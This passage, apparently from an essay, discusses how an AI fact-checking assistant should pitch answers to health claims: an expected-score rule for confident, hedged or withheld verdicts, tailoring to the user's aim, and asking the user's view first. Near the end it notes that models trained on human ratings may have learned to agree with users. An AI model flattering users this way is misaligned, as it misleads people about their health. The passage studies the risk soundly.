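OpenAI's ranking of outcomes can be turned into a rule of this kind, although the company does not say how much better one outcome is than the next. Suppose a confident right answer scores 2, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −5. If the AI has a chance *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

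confident answer: 2*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 5

hedged answer: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

A confident answer scores best when *p* is above 80%, a hedged answer between 50% and 80%, and no answer below 50%. If the penalties for wrong answers are four times as large, at −4 for a hedged answer and −20 for a confident one, the assistant should be confident only above about 94% and give no verdict below 80%.

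Not answering a health question, however, can do harm. A woman who gets no answer may leave her fever untreated, so a score of 0 for not answering is too generous. Below the threshold, the assistant should still show her the evidence and tell her whom to ask.

The user's aim would also change the answer. Someone with a fever needs a short verdict and advice to contact a midwife or doctor. Someone arguing with a relative needs evidence the relative might accept. A student learning to read medical studies might want to work out for themselves why the sibling comparison matters.

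This default saves each user from the parts they don't need, but it is the hardest to carry out. The assistant needs well-calibrated confidence on the kind of question asked, and it may misread the user's aim. In the study by Wack and Warren, an AI classified 24.4% of the requests to Grok as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some users tag the bot only to mock another person. A bare "is this true?" gives few clues about what the user wants. The changing format can also confuse people who compare answers, since one friend might get a firm verdict and another a list of passages for the same claim. The assistant can limit the confusion by saying why it has withheld a verdict, and it should give both friends the same facts.

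### Asking for the user's view first

The assistant can also ask what the user thinks, and why, before giving its verdict. For the paracetamol claim, it might ask, "What have you heard that makes you think it might be true?" If the user mentions studies that found a link, the assistant can explain the sibling comparison. If the user mentions the president's warning, it can separate what officials announced from what researchers have found.

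People who state their view before seeing the AI's answer may examine that answer more carefully, although experiments have produced mixed results. Knowing the user's view also lets the assistant address their specific mistake and leave out what they already know.

The drawback is that users must send an extra message before they get any help, and some will not send it. Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of Grok's users in their data used it only once. Their data were a random sample of Grok's replies, so some of these people probably used it at other times, but the figure still suggests that many people ask Grok only a single question. The delay also has no obvious benefit for someone deciding whether to take a tablet.

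Asking first can also make the answer worse. The user's reply may reveal what they believe, and models trained on people's ratings may have learned that people like agreement. A developer could reduce this risk by having the assistant search for evidence and settle on a verdict before it sees the reply. The assistant could also answer straight away and then ask what prompted the question, so that users in a hurry can leave and others can continue.
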